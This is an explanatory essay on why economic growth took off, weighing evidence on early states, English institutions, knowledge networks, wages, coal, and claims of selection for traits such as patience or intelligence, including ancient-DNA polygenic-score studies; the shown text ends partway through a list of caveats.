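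The population record is strong evidence against a large jump in growth after writing, but not against a modest one. Suppose the population was growing by 0.05 percent a year before writing, which multiplies it about 4.5 times over 3,000 years. If writing and states had doubled that rate, the population would have grown 20-fold, a difference that would be hard to miss even in the poor figures for the ancient world. If they had raised the rate by only a tenth, the population would have ended up 16 percent larger than it would have been otherwise, which nobody could detect in figures that may be off by 75 percent.

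### More people, similar incomes

In a Malthusian economy, the benefits of early states should lead to larger populations rather than higher incomes. Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested that prediction across countries in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*.

In their model, income settles at a level that depends only on what children cost and what share of their income parents spend on them. If each child has one parent and costs 100 units to raise, and parents spend a quarter of their income on children, income settles at 400 units. Better ploughs don't change that level, and neither would better courts or roads.

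Ashraf and Galor needed a measure of early technology that wasn't itself a result of population. They counted the years since most people within each modern country's borders began living by farming. The reasoning comes from the geographer Jared Diamond, who argued that early farmers got a head start because they could feed people who didn't farm, and those people developed writing, science, cities and states. To measure land productivity, Ashraf and Galor combined the share of land that is arable with an index of soil and temperature. They had income estimates for only 31 countries in the year 1500, and in those countries they found the following:

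| | Population density | Income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent more years since farming began | 1.34 percent higher | 0.16 percent higher |
| 1 percent more productive land | 0.58 percent higher | 0.04 percent higher |

At those rates, a country that had farmed for twice as long as another would have had about 2.5 times as many people per square kilometre, but incomes only 12 percent higher. Neither income effect was statistically distinguishable from zero.

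They also tried a direct index of technology, which scores societies on communications, industry, transport and farming. A society needs true writing to get the top score in communications. In the year 1000, a 1 percent higher score was associated with about 4.3 percent more people per square kilometre but no detectable difference in income.

With so few countries, the income estimates are imprecise. The first estimate is also compatible with an effect of about 0.4 percent, which would make a country with twice the farming history about a third richer. The incomes come from Maddison, and they would be useless for this test if he had filled gaps in the data by assuming that Malthus was right. Ashraf and Galor checked for this by giving less weight to countries with identical income figures, and the estimate for 1500 barely changed. The larger effect on population is better supported, since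 it also appears in the full set of 147 countries.

The advantage of starting farming early shrank over time. A 1 percent longer farming history was associated with 1.9 percent more people per square kilometre in the year 1, 1.5 percent more in 1000 and 1.1 percent more in 1500. If early writing and government had set off self-reinforcing growth, the lead should have widened, unless latecomers could copy what the early starters had learned. They often could, so the shrinking lead is only weak evidence against self-reinforcing growth.

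### Bursts of prosperity

Incomes did sometimes rise for generations before 1700. The sociologist Jack Goldstone calls these episodes efflorescences, spurts in which population, living standards, cities and technology all advanced together (*Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, 2002). His examples include medieval Europe, Golden Age Holland and Qing China.

Classical Greece and Song China also fit the description. The historian Ian Morris estimates that consumption per person in Greece rose by 50 to 100 percent from 800 to 300 BC, while the population grew several times over. That was a huge change for an ancient society, but even a doubling over 500 years is only 0.14 percent a year. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated that Song China produced about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, and that output per person was six times what it had been in 806. Another historian, Donald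 Wagner, has questioned how Hartwell arrived at those numbers.

War explains part of the Song decline. In the 1120s, Jurchen armies from the northeast took northern China, including the capital and much of the iron industry, and the Mongols conquered the rest by 1279. It's harder to say why Greek growth ended. Macedon and then Rome conquered the Greek cities, but conquest didn't immediately make them poor.

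Even without invaders, population growth tended to erode the gains. *Culture and the Great Escape* argues that faster innovation could bring lasting growth in incomes only if people also moved out of farming and had fewer children. Most bursts were also narrower than the Industrial Revolution. *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?* (Goldstone, 2015) defines modern growth as a sustained acceleration in income per person that comes from innovation in energy, materials, transport, production and government together.

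Goldstone thinks that even Britain and the Netherlands had only bursts of growth until at least 1750. In *Dating the Great Divergence* (2021), he argues that their incomes rose for a few decades at a time and then stagnated, and that before 1800 their incomes were not much higher than the peaks Italy and China had reached hundreds of years earlier.

The economic historian Stephen Broadberry objects that this mixes up two patterns. His *Historical national accounting and dating the Great Divergence* separates economies that grew and then shrank from those that grew and kept their gains. Forty years of growth at 0.5 percent raises incomes by 22 percent. Three such periods make people 82 percent richer if each gain lasts, but no richer if a slump wipes out the gain each time. Broadberry finds the second pattern in Britain and Holland from the mid-fourteenth century onwards. If he is right, we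 need to explain why older states didn't keep their gains, as well as why they didn't grow faster.

### Crops that were easy to tax

One possible answer is that many states weren't organised to make people more productive. According to a theory that goes back to Adam Smith, farming produced a surplus, which supported rulers, officials and soldiers. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) argues instead that the rise of states depended on whether anyone could take the food.

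Farmers harvest wheat, rice and maize in a short season and then have to store the grain for the rest of the year. A tax collector therefore knows when to come, and the grain keeps well on the journey to the capital. Cassava is harder to tax because farmers can leave it in the ground until they need it, and it rots soon after they dig it up. Roots and tubers are also heavy to move because they are about 70 percent water.

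On this view, a state doesn't need a surplus to get started, because taxes can create one. Suppose 100 farmers grow 1,000 sacks of grain and each needs 10 to live, so nothing is left over. A ruler starts taking grain and the population falls to 80. With more land each, the remaining farmers grow 900 sacks in total and eat 800, which leaves a surplus of 100 for the ruler even though total output has fallen.

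Mayshar and colleagues tested the idea on records of more than 1,200 pre-industrial societies. People might grow cereals because a ruler made them, so the researchers used how well the local climate suited cereals compared with roots. Societies that grew cereals had more layers of political authority and heavier taxes. Those that lived on roots had about as little hierarchy as societies that didn't farm at all, and more productive land didn't by itself lead to more hierarchy. When new crops crossed the Atlantic after 1492, political hierarchy tended to grow in places where they increased the advantage of cereals over roots.

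These tests are indirect, and Mayshar and colleagues acknowledge that none of them is conclusive. Cereals might also have led to states because they are easier to trade, or because villages needed leaders to run shared granaries.

Taxation doesn't have to make farmers worse off either. In their formal model, the ruler cares only about revenue, but farmers still do better than they would with no state, because the ruler keeps bandits away and takes less than the bandits would. In University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), Mayshar calls productive root crops a "curse of plenty" that held back economic development. So a tax-collecting state can improve coordination, but protecting and counting harvests doesn't teach anyone how to grow more the next year.

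### What made states larger

Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, helped found Seshat, a database of past societies. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) used it to compare explanations for the growth of states. Their data cover 373 societies in 35 regions from 9600 BC to AD 1900. They used three measures of complexity: a society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchy and the sophistication of its government. They tested which of 17 factors in one century helped predict complexity in the next.

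The best predictors of whether a society became larger and more complex were productive farms, a long history of agriculture, and advanced weapons in its region. The strongest predictor was the spread of iron and cavalry. Empires of around 3 million square kilometres appeared in each major region of Eurasia three or four centuries after cavalry did, and the maximum size then stayed about the same for nearly 2,000 years.

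Public works, irrigation, markets, money and information systems such as writing had no consistent effect once the model included farming and war. Turchin and colleagues think these probably helped to maintain large states rather than create them. They also found that more sophisticated government was followed by more productive farming, though the effect was not particularly strong. This is the most relevant result for the coordination thesis, because the three main measures describe a state's size and organisation rather than its economic growth.

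The Seshat data do not support the theory about cereals, since whether a society's main crop was a grain or a root made no consistent difference. But this test differs from the one in the cereal study, because Turchin and colleagues control for how complex a society was a century earlier. A crop that had shaped the society's hierarchy long before would therefore show little further effect.

Critics have attacked Seshat's data. Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues, in *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, examined an earlier Seshat study of religion and found that no named expert had checked the religious data for 63 percent of its societies. The scholar whom the database credited with checking the most societies said she had checked none. For one region of China, 110 entries came from only 16 separate observations, which research assistants had copied from one period to the next.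 They applied an observation about ritual in the Shang dynasty to every Chinese state until the Ming, more than 2,000 years later.

Turchin pointed out that these critics work on a rival database. That gives them a motive, but it doesn't show that their criticism is wrong. The Seshat team later retracted the religion study after a separate critique of how the study handled missing data. The corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, reported that the main findings had not changed significantly.

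The 2022 study used a newer release of the data, and it is easier to establish whether an army had horses than whether people believed their gods cared about morality. But copying entries forward would be a serious problem for any method that depends on changes from one century to the next, because it hides some changes and misdates others. There are also few independent checks. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of the field, counts eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which use Seshat. The finding about war is plausible, but markets and writing could lack support partly because the records of them are poor.

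### Europe without an empire

If war and taxation built the largest states, those states may have been bad for growth in the long run. The historian Walter Scheidel makes this case in *Escape from Rome* (2019). Rome ruled most of Europe's people, but after the western empire fell in the fifth century, nobody rebuilt it. In China, one dynasty after another reunited the country. Scheidel thinks geography explains much of this difference, because China bordered the steppe and faced a constant threat from mounted nomads, while most of western Europe was far from the steppe.

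He argues that competition between European states, and between kings, nobles, churches and towns within them, gave new ideas more chances. Rulers who needed money for wars had to bargain with merchants and assemblies. Thinkers and entrepreneurs rejected by one ruler could try another. Columbus, for example, failed to persuade the king of Portugal and then found backing in Castile. When the Ming court ended its ocean voyages in the 1430s, Chinese captains had no rival court to turn to.

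Fragmentation also had drawbacks. European states fought each other constantly, and borders and tolls made markets smaller. It cannot explain the timing of the Industrial Revolution, because Europe had already been divided for more than 1,200 years. India was also divided for long periods without industrialising. Scheidel can reply that fragmentation was necessary but not sufficient, which is reasonable but hard to test with only one Industrial Revolution.

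The two bursts of growth fit his argument fairly well. Greece consisted of hundreds of independent cities that shared a language. Song China was an empire, but it faced strong rivals on its northern border. Scheidel's view implies that more coordination is not always better, because putting everyone under one government can slow growth. His view is compatible with growth being helped by a different kind of coordination, in which people exchange ideas across borders that no single ruler controls, as Hanson's network of experts did.

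### Which kind of coordination matters?

This record is evidence against the general claim that better coordination speeds up growth. It is consistent with a narrower claim, that growth speeds up when people get better at creating useful knowledge and passing it on. Early writing helped little with either. Few people could read, and many of the surviving Mesopotamian tablets are accounts of grain, labour and taxes. In terms of the idea production function, an empire could raise output or support more people without bringing people looking for better techniques into closer contact.

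The narrower claim would be circular if "useful" coordination just meant whatever kind came before growth. To test it, historians would have to measure how quickly techniques spread, and to how many people, without looking at growth first.

Song China is a hard case even for the narrower claim. It had printed books, including farming manuals, and in 1012 the emperor had a fast-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam, distributed to farmers in the Yangzi region. This was a coordinated effort to spread useful knowledge, and it probably helped feed a growing population. But a better seed raises harvests only once, and for growth to last, people had to keep finding and spreading new techniques faster than the population could absorb the gains.

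## Did institutions and networks of specialists cause the Industrial Revolution?

People in England did eventually find new techniques faster than population growth could absorb the gains. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) estimate that productivity started growing around 1600, two centuries before the traditional date of around 1800, when factories and steam engines were spreading. If they are right, some of the best-known explanations rely on causes that came too late to have started this growth.

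### Dating growth from wages and plagues

Nobody measured England's output in 1400, but records of builders' wages go back to the thirteenth century. Historians have also estimated the population from manor records and, after 1540, from parish registers. Bouscasse and colleagues infer productivity from these two series. They assume that wages fall when more people work the same land and rise when those people become more productive. In their simplest model:

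productivity = wage × population^α × a constant

Here α measures how steeply wages fall as the population grows. The Black Death makes it possible to estimate α because it killed a large share of the population for reasons that had little to do with the economy. Wages and population in the 1340s and 1360s imply an α of 0.7. If the population halves and productivity stays the same, wages should rise by 62 percent. If the population grows by half and wages don't fall, productivity must have risen by about 33 percent.

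English wages rose after the Black Death and fell again as the population recovered. By the 1630s wages and population were both almost exactly where they had been around 1300, which leaves almost no room for productivity growth in between. Later in the seventeenth century, wages were higher than the old relationship with population would allow. The full model, which adds capital and lets land become less important after 1760, gives these estimates:

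| Period | Productivity growth per decade |
|---|---|
| 1250–1600 | 0 percent |
| 1600–1800 | 2 percent |
| 1810–1860 | 5 percent |

The starting date is less certain than the table suggests. In the simple model, there is a 60 percent chance that growth began before the 1640s and a 73 percent chance that it began before the 1680s. The evidence for 1600 is stronger in the fuller versions, and Bouscasse and colleagues get a similar date when they use other wage series or allow for people working more days per year. The economic historian Gregory Clark had earlier estimated that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, but part of that result came from an error in the data.

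"Productivity" here is as broad as "technology" in the growth models, so better ploughs, wider trade, new property rules and more skilful workers would all raise it. We can use the estimates to rule out causes that came too late, but not to work out which of the earlier ones mattered.

### Parliament, property and Atlantic trade

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that the new regime laid the foundation for growth by dividing power between Parliament, the Crown and the common-law courts. People have less reason to invest when their ruler can seize their property or refuse to repay money they lent him. This could help explain why Britain pulled ahead of France, where the king faced fewer checks.

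The timing is a serious problem for this explanation. In the simple model, English productivity had already risen 34 percent between 1600 and 1680. It grew 3.2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2 percent from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5 percent from 1680 to 1810, with no jump after 1688.

But the new regime could still have kept growth going. Dan Bogart and Gary Richardson stress that Parliament reorganised property rights over the following century through thousands of acts, many of which allowed landowners to enclose fields or local bodies to improve roads and rivers. Bogart estimates that road freight charges fell by about 40 percent between 1750 and 1820. We can't tell from a steady growth rate whether growth would have faded without these changes.

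Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson (2005) argue that Atlantic trade enriched merchants, who then demanded secure property rights and won them through the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution. Placing the growth of trade before secure property rights fits the dates better. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, probably in large part because of trade.

However, Spain, Portugal, France and the Netherlands also traded across the Atlantic. Acemoglu and his colleagues reply that trade strengthened merchants only where the ruler's power was already limited, as in England and the Netherlands. That would explain why Spain fell behind, but not why the Dutch, who had both Atlantic trade and limits on their rulers, didn't industrialise first. In *'The Holy Land of Industrialism'*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2021) similarly finds it hard to see why the trade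 would have set off an Industrial Revolution only in Britain.

Older institutions avoid the timing problem. In 1992 the economic historian Robert Allen described how English farmers slowly gained rights over their land. Royal courts began protecting freeholders in the twelfth century, serfdom collapsed after the Black Death, and the Crown later protected tenants from eviction. By the sixteenth century many small farmers could expect to benefit from improving their land. This fits a start around 1600, but a change that took 600 years would also fit many other dates.

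### Scholars and craftsmen

Mokyr's own explanation is about knowledge. He received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying "the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2025). He thinks earlier growth came mostly from wider markets and a finer division of labour. People invented things before the Industrial Revolution, but not often enough to drive the whole economy.

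Mokyr (2016), in *Science, Technology, and Knowledge*, distinguishes knowledge of how nature works from knowledge of how to do something. People can follow a technique without knowing why it works, but then they have little to guide them in improving it or using it for something else. Understanding also doesn't automatically lead to techniques. Mokyr thinks the Greeks and Romans may have known enough to make eyeglasses, but they never did.

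Growth can sustain itself if scholarly and practical knowledge improve each other, which is easier when scholars and craftsmen talk. From the sixteenth century, European scholars exchanged letters and books across borders in what they called the Republic of Letters. By the eighteenth century, some scholars were writing about metals, machines and mines, and industrialists were asking them for advice. The engineer John Smeaton tested scale models and could calculate how large a water wheel a pump needed.

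This network could help explain why industrialisation began in Europe rather than China, but not why Britain came before France, because French scholars belonged to the same network and were ahead of the British in the theory of machines. Mokyr argues that Britain came first because it had more and better craftsmen who could build, install and repair what others had designed. In the 1790s a Frenchman called Senot designed a screw-cutting lathe a few years before the English engineer Henry Maudslay. Nobody in France developed Senot's lathe, while Maudslay became famous and trained some of the best engineers of the next generation.

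It is also unclear how much the scholars contributed. Mokyr accepts that most of what they knew before 1800 had limited practical value. British coal output rose 1,300 percent in a century, and practical men such as the surveyor William Smith worked out where to find the coal. The gentlemen of the Geological Society took little interest in prospecting. Mokyr's theory is also hard to date, since the change in attitudes he describes took centuries. The Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) calls the winners fully deserving but notes that innovation-driven growth "is not yet fully explained".

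The best direct evidence that knowledge networks promote invention comes from Germany. After the Seven Years' War ended in 1763, German rulers supported economic societies, which held lectures, kept libraries and gave prizes for useful inventions. Cinnirella, Hornung and Koschnick (2024), in *Flow of Ideas*, mapped more than 3,300 members of 15 societies onto a grid of squares 15 km wide. Places with twice as many members per square kilometre had 21 percent more high-value patents between 1877 and 1914, and 16 percent more exhibitors at the 1873 World's Fair in Vienna.

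Inventive places may simply have had more people who wanted to join. To deal with this, Cinnirella and colleagues estimated the effect using distance to the nearest society's seat, since people who lived far away were less likely to join. The estimated effect on patents was slightly larger, at 25 percent. This method works only if being close to a seat didn't increase patenting in some other way. They found no sign that the societies had chosen centres of business or learning, or that places near the seats had already been attracting more notable people.

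They also found that places with members in the same society later patented more similar technologies, by about as much as places connected by a railway, while places with members in different societies showed no such similarity. In Saxony, pairs of counties with members began to set up the same kinds of textile works only after the society opened in 1764. It would be hard to explain why belonging to the same society mattered if the members had simply been more able people.

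These societies show that networks can direct and encourage invention, but the societies opened more than 150 years after English growth began. Cinnirella and colleagues accept that their results are not evidence about the origins of Britain's Industrial Revolution. Many societies also set up vocational schools, so some of the effect may have come from training rather than from contact between members.

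### Expensive workers or cheap ones?

In 2009 Allen offered an explanation based on prices. British wages were high and coal was cheap, so inventors in Britain had more to gain from machines that replaced workers or burned coal. Suppose a machine costs £30 a year to run and does the work of five spinners, who each earn £8 a year in England and £5 in France. The machine would save £10 a year in England but lose £5 in France, even if the two countries' inventors were equally clever and well connected.

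The calculation changes if English workers also get more done. If one English spinner does as much as 1.6 French ones, the machine replaces eight French spinners, whose wages also come to £40, so it saves just as much in France. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, argue that this was roughly the situation. They think that, after allowing for productivity, unskilled labour was no cheaper in France and highly skilled labour was considerably cheaper in England.

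They also compared 41 English counties to see where the textile industry grew. To measure mechanical skill, they counted the men over 60 in the 1851 census who worked as mechanics and toolmakers. Most of these men would have started their apprenticeships in the 1790s. In their main estimate for 1831, a county with 10 percent more of each factor had the following share of men working in textiles, compared with an otherwise similar county:

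| 10 percent more of | Share of men in textiles |
|---|---|
| Mechanics and toolmakers | 21 percent higher |
| Farm wages in the 1760s | 44 percent lower |
| Access to markets in 1750 | 8 percent higher |

The high-wage cloth districts of southern England had the most to gain from saving labour, yet they failed to mechanise. Gloucestershire led the woollen industry in the mid-eighteenth century but had few mechanics. West Yorkshire, with lower wages and more mechanics, took over the industry.

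This is strong evidence against the simplest version of Allen's theory. Allen could reply that high British wages gave people a reason to invent the machines, and that manufacturers then put them wherever labour was cheapest. The comparison also uses the wages of male farm workers, while many mill workers were women and children. But if saving expensive labour was the main motive, it is odd that manufacturers with the most expensive labour were so slow to buy the machines.

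Cause and effect are hard to separate with only 41 counties. New textile mills may have led more boys to become mechanics, and VoxEU's *Human capital formation during first industrial revolution* describes research on whether steam engines created skills. Kelly and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of skill using the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780, which tended to be lower in counties with many skilled metalworkers. The estimated effect remained large, though less precise.

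In their explanation, transport improved before the machines came. Better rivers, canals and roads let regions with poor soil buy food from elsewhere and specialise in manufacturing. Craftsmen in regions that made watches, tools and iron goods could later switch to building machinery, while people in regions that made nails or cheap cloth learned little they could use later. British guilds were also weak, so a growing trade could quickly take on more apprentices. Trade and apprenticeship therefore helped to produce the mechanics' valuable skills.

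Organisation could also make up for a shortage of skill. Boulton and Watt, the leading makers of steam engines, often couldn't find good enough craftsmen, so they offered a standard range of engine sizes, kept spare parts in stock and divided the work into specialised jobs.

The county comparison can't test causes that all the counties shared. Parliament and the common law were the same in Yorkshire as in Gloucestershire, and both counties had access to European science. Kelly and colleagues used lawyers per person as a rough measure of how secure property was, and the number of booksellers as a measure of learning. Neither helped explain where the textile industry grew, but that is little evidence about whether England would have industrialised under an absolute king.

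### Coal, colonies and scarce land

The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argues in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that England and the Yangzi delta had similar living standards and similarly well-developed markets until the late eighteenth century. Both were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. In his view, England escaped this shortage because it could get cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas and had coal close to its industries. China's largest coal deposits were far from the delta. This account explains why the two economies diverged without assuming that people in either were more capable or better organised.

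The productivity estimates partly support the idea that England escaped a shortage of land. Bouscasse and colleagues find that 1 percent more land would have raised output by 0.54 percent before industrialisation, but by only 0.29 percent in 1860. Steam engines were one reason, because coal replaced energy that had come from crops, pasture and woodland. Estimated productivity growth between 1800 and 1870 is 16 percent per decade if the model assumes that land stayed as important as before, but only 5 percent if land is allowed to become less important.

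Much of what looks like faster improvement may therefore have come from needing less land. But these estimates can't separate the effect of coal from the effect of colonies, because they rely on land rents having risen only modestly after 1760 while the population and the capital stock grew very quickly. Imported cotton and sugar would also have held rents down, because English farmers no longer had to produce substitutes.

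The case for colonies as a cause of the Industrial Revolution is weaker than the case for coal. Mokyr points out that French sugar colonies were more productive than British ones, which needed protection from cheaper French sugar. Enslaved people in North America grew much of the cotton for British mills, but Britain no longer ruled the regions that grew it by the time cotton became central to Atlantic trade, so British manufacturers needed access to American land but not necessarily political control of it.

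Kelly and colleagues found that being near coal didn't help to explain where textiles grew, since many early mills ran on water power. But coal could still have mattered through mechanical skill, because cheap heat had supported metalworking for centuries. In their figures, a county twice as far from coal had about a fifth to a quarter fewer mechanics, which at the rates above implies roughly 40 percent fewer men in textiles. Comparing counties with the same number of mechanics hides this effect. Being near coal also strongly predicted where metal industries grew.

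England's coal had always been there, though, so it can't explain the timing by itself. It became much more useful once people knew how to drain deep mines, smelt iron with coke and build efficient engines. Coal helps explain why these inventions paid so well in Britain, but not why people were able to make them.

### Why the growth lasted

For much of the period after 1600, England's growth could have been another temporary burst like those in classical Greece and Song China. In the model of Bouscasse and colleagues, population growth still limits wages eventually, but the population responds so slowly that this can take centuries.

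The long-run limit on wages depends heavily on land. In the version of the model that allows for changes in working days, productivity growth of 6 percent per decade would eventually raise wages fourfold if land stayed as important as it was before industrialisation, but 19-fold if land were only as important as it was in 1860. Reducing the need for land could therefore turn a temporary rise in incomes into a much larger one, as long as productivity kept growing.

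Growth may have continued partly because invention became a profession. Hanlon's *The Rise of the Engineer* (2022) studied more than 11,000 British patents from 1700 to 1849. Engineers accounted for almost no patents before 1760, about 10 percent in 1800–10, 20 percent by the 1840s and nearly 30 percent by the 1860s. They averaged 2.1 patents each, compared with 1.5 for all inventors, and worked on a wider range of technologies. Their patents also did better on most measures of quality.

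Hanlon followed individuals who changed occupation to test whether the people who became engineers were already the best inventors. Joseph Bramah, for example, called himself a cabinet maker in his early patents. By 1795 he was an engineer, and he went on to patent a beer engine, a paper-making machine and a fountain pen. After people began to call themselves engineers, they worked with others more often and filed about 0.25 more patents a year, compared with an average of 0.32 in this group.

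Some of that increase is automatic, because people appear as engineers only in a year when they file a patent. Excluding that first year reduces the gain to 0.07, which Hanlon thinks is an underestimate. People may also have adopted the title when their inventing was already going well. Still, differences in inborn ability can't explain the gain, because the comparison is between the same people before and after the change. This comparison is some of the best evidence that specialisation itself made inventors more productive.

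Similarly, the people in charge of major building projects became more experienced. In the 1730s Parliament chose Charles Labelye to build Westminster Bridge, Britain's most expensive infrastructure project of the half-century, although he had never worked on a major engineering project. Between 1600 and 1760, about 75 percent of the people in charge of major projects were running one for the first time, compared with about 35 percent after 1760. Smeaton ran 18 major projects and trained five engineers who later ran their own.

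These engineers came far too late to have started English growth, which itself helped create their profession. The historian of engineering Alec Skempton pointed out that there were large projects before 1760, but too few to employ a body of trained specialists. Hanlon's growth model has a similar threshold. At first, people make discoveries only by chance while doing other work. Once they have accumulated enough knowledge, inventing full time becomes worthwhile and growth speeds up, provided that inventors can profit from their ideas and learn the necessary skills cheaply.

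Hanson had made a similar guess in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*. He thinks scientific ways of thinking appeared in many times and places without being very useful, and that the network of science-like specialists he credits with industrial growth could not form until the economy reached "a critical scale and density". Skempton's observation about engineers fits this guess, but Song China is harder to reconcile with it because it had large cities, printed books and far more people than eighteenth-century Britain. Hanson could answer that the number of connected specialists matters more than the number of people, but he doesn't say how many were needed.

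France shows that having trained specialists wasn't enough either. It had well-established engineering schools, and its engineers filed more patents than other inventors. Yet engineers' share of French patents did not rise sharply between 1791 and 1843, and nearly 12 percent of the engineers who patented in France were British. The French government trained engineers mainly to design public works, often for the military, while British engineers depended more on private customers. British engineers could also more easily find skilled craftsmen to build their designs.

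## Had people themselves become more capable by the time of the Industrial Revolution?

British engineers depended on unusually good craftsmen, so perhaps the people of Britain had become more capable than their ancestors. They might have inherited different traits, or eaten better and learned more. Either would give the individual explanation a change in people at about the right time, which it lacks for farming.

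### Survival of the richest

The economic historian Gregory Clark makes the best-known case for an inherited change. In a Malthusian economy the average couple raises only about two children to adulthood, but rich English couples raised more. *Malthus and Darwin*, a chapter of Clark's book *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), reports from 2,731 wills made between 1580 and 1640 that men who left less than £25 typically had fewer than two surviving children, while men who left £1,000 or more had over four. Records of the king's tenants suggest the rich already had this advantage in 1250.

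There weren't enough high positions for all these children, so many of them moved down the social scale. Merchants' sons became petty traders, and the sons of large landowners became smallholders. Clark thinks they brought habits such as patience and hard work, and that these habits gradually spread through the population. He leaves open how parents passed them on. In *Urbanization, Health and Income in Malthusian Europe*, he writes that the process favoured the culture, "and perhaps even the genes", of people oriented towards economic success.

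Boberg-Fazlic, Sharp and Weisdorf, in *Survival of the Richest?*, checked the claim against registers from 26 English parishes. They compared gentry, merchants and professionals with labourers and small farmers:

| Period in which the father married or had his first child | Extra surviving children in the richer groups |
|---|---|
| Before 1575 | 1.8 |
| 1575–1624 | 1.3 |
| 1625–1674 | 0.8 |
| 1675–1774 | None |
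| 1775–1824 | 0.6 fewer |

The richer groups had more children at first, mainly because the women married younger. This advantage was gone by about 1700, a date that is compatible with Clark's argument. But there were never many rich families. Before 1750, only about 5 to 10 percent of the men in each lower group had fathers in the top two groups, while around half of merchants and professionals came from lower groups. Successful families therefore had little influence on everyone else, at least within a generation or two.

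Estimates of how many surviving children each class had also depend on whether researchers count people who never married or had no children. De la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf (2019) counted them in *Childlessness, celibacy and net fertility in pre-industrial England* and found that the middle class had the most surviving children, ahead of both the rich and the poor. This may help Clark's argument, since middle-class parents were more likely to invest in their children's skills.

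A more serious problem is that richer people also had more surviving children outside England. Bowles (2007), in *Commentary on Clark, Gregory, A Farewell to Alms*, lists studies that found this in Sweden, Germany, France and Kenya. Parents in several of these places passed on their wealth at least as reliably as the English did. If survival of the richest was common, it can't explain why the Industrial Revolution began in England.

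### How far could selection have changed people?

Animal and plant breeders predict the effect of selection with a short formula called the breeder's equation:

change in the average per generation = h² × S

S is how far the parents' average is above the average of their whole generation, counting each parent once per surviving child. The heritability, h², is the share of that advantage that their children inherit. If h² is 0.3 and S is 0.05 standard deviations, the average rises by 0.015 standard deviations a generation, or 0.3 over the roughly 20 generations between 1250 and 1800.

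Even a change this small could, in principle, have given England many more people capable of exceptional work. If the trait follows a bell curve, about 1,350 people in a million start out more than three standard deviations above the average. After 20 generations of slow selection, about 3,470 in a million would be above the same mark, 2.6 times as many.

Clark's wills give a rough idea of whether an S of 0.05 is realistic. Suppose men two standard deviations above the average in wealth had four children, and men two below it had two. Each standard deviation of wealth then adds half a child, or about 17 percent of the average of three. Bowles cites a correlation of about 0.2 between earnings and a modern measure of fatalism. If the favoured trait had the same correlation with wealth in 1600, S would be about 0.03. The trait's average would then rise by 0.2 standard deviations in 20 generations,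 and the number of exceptional people would almost double.

The true figure could easily be lower. Impulsiveness is the modern measure closest to the habits Clark describes, and in the research Bowles cites it had no statistically significant effect on earnings. Men also became rich through inheritance, whatever their abilities. Clark himself reports that wealth was a much better predictor than literacy of how many children a man left, so selection for anything like book learning was probably weak.

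Bowles also argues that a family's advantage fades too quickly to matter, but this fading does not rule out a lasting change in the population. If the correlation in personality between fathers and sons is 0.13, and genes account for all of it, the correlation between great-grandfathers and great-grandsons is only about 0.03. The great-grandfather's genes are spread among many descendants, however, so they remain in the population even as the family resemblance fades. The fading would matter more if sons acquired their traits only by copying their fathers, because a habit they failed to copy could disappear.

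### Selection for investing in children

In *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth*, Galor and Moav (2002) propose that selection acted on how people raise children. Collins (2011) explains in *Natural selection and economic growth* that one type of person in their model inherits a stronger preference for having many children, and the other for investing in each child.

While most people are poor, the investors have an advantage because their children earn more and can afford to raise more children of their own. As investors become more common, they set off the same feedback between schooling and technology as in Galor and Weil's model. Eventually even the other type starts to pay for schooling, and growth takes off. After that, the investors no longer have more children than the other type. The reversal in the English parish registers fits this last step, although the cost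 of raising children or changes in the age of marriage could also explain it.

Selection would have taken a very long time. If 1 percent of people are investors and they have 5 percent more surviving children than everyone else, investors become half of the population after about 94 generations, or 2,700 years. After 20 generations they are still under 3 percent. This fits the long history that Galor and Moav have in mind, but not a change that began in medieval England. The model also assumes the inherited preference without giving evidence for it, so it shows only that selection could have led to growth if such a preference existed.

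### What ancient DNA can and cannot show

Geneticists can now look for selection directly by comparing the DNA of people who lived at different times. In the largest study so far, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. Populations moved and mixed a great deal over this period, so the researchers tested whether knowing when someone lived helped to predict their genes after accounting for their relatedness to everyone else in the sample.

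To study complex traits, they used polygenic scores. Researchers compare the DNA of many living people with, for example, their intelligence test results, and find thousands of genetic variants that are each slightly more common among people who do well. They give each variant a weight, and a person's score is the sum of the weights for the variants that person carries. Researchers can then apply the same weights to the DNA of someone who died 8,000 years ago.

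Akbari and colleagues found that the score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations per ten thousand years (standard error 0.12). The score for years of schooling rose by 0.63 and the score for household income by 1.12. The trend in the schooling score also appeared when they used weights from East Asian studies, and more weakly with weights from within-family studies, so migration within Europe is unlikely to explain it.

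Even taken at face value, this is weak evidence for a change just before the Industrial Revolution. The score rose by an average of about 0.04 standard deviations per 20 generations, compared with 0.3 for the trait itself in the breeder's example, although the two are in different units. Most of the rise happened more than about 2,000 years ago, and the trend since then has been close to zero. A brief change in England alone could still be too small or too local for this method to detect.

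There are also good reasons not to take the scores at face value as measures of ability in the past:

- **The traits are modern.** Nobody in 6000 BC went to school or took an intelligence test. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans*, an earlier study of ancient DNA, warns that genetic studies of intelligence partly measure performance in Western education. A variant that helps a child sit through lessons today might have done something quite different for a herder.
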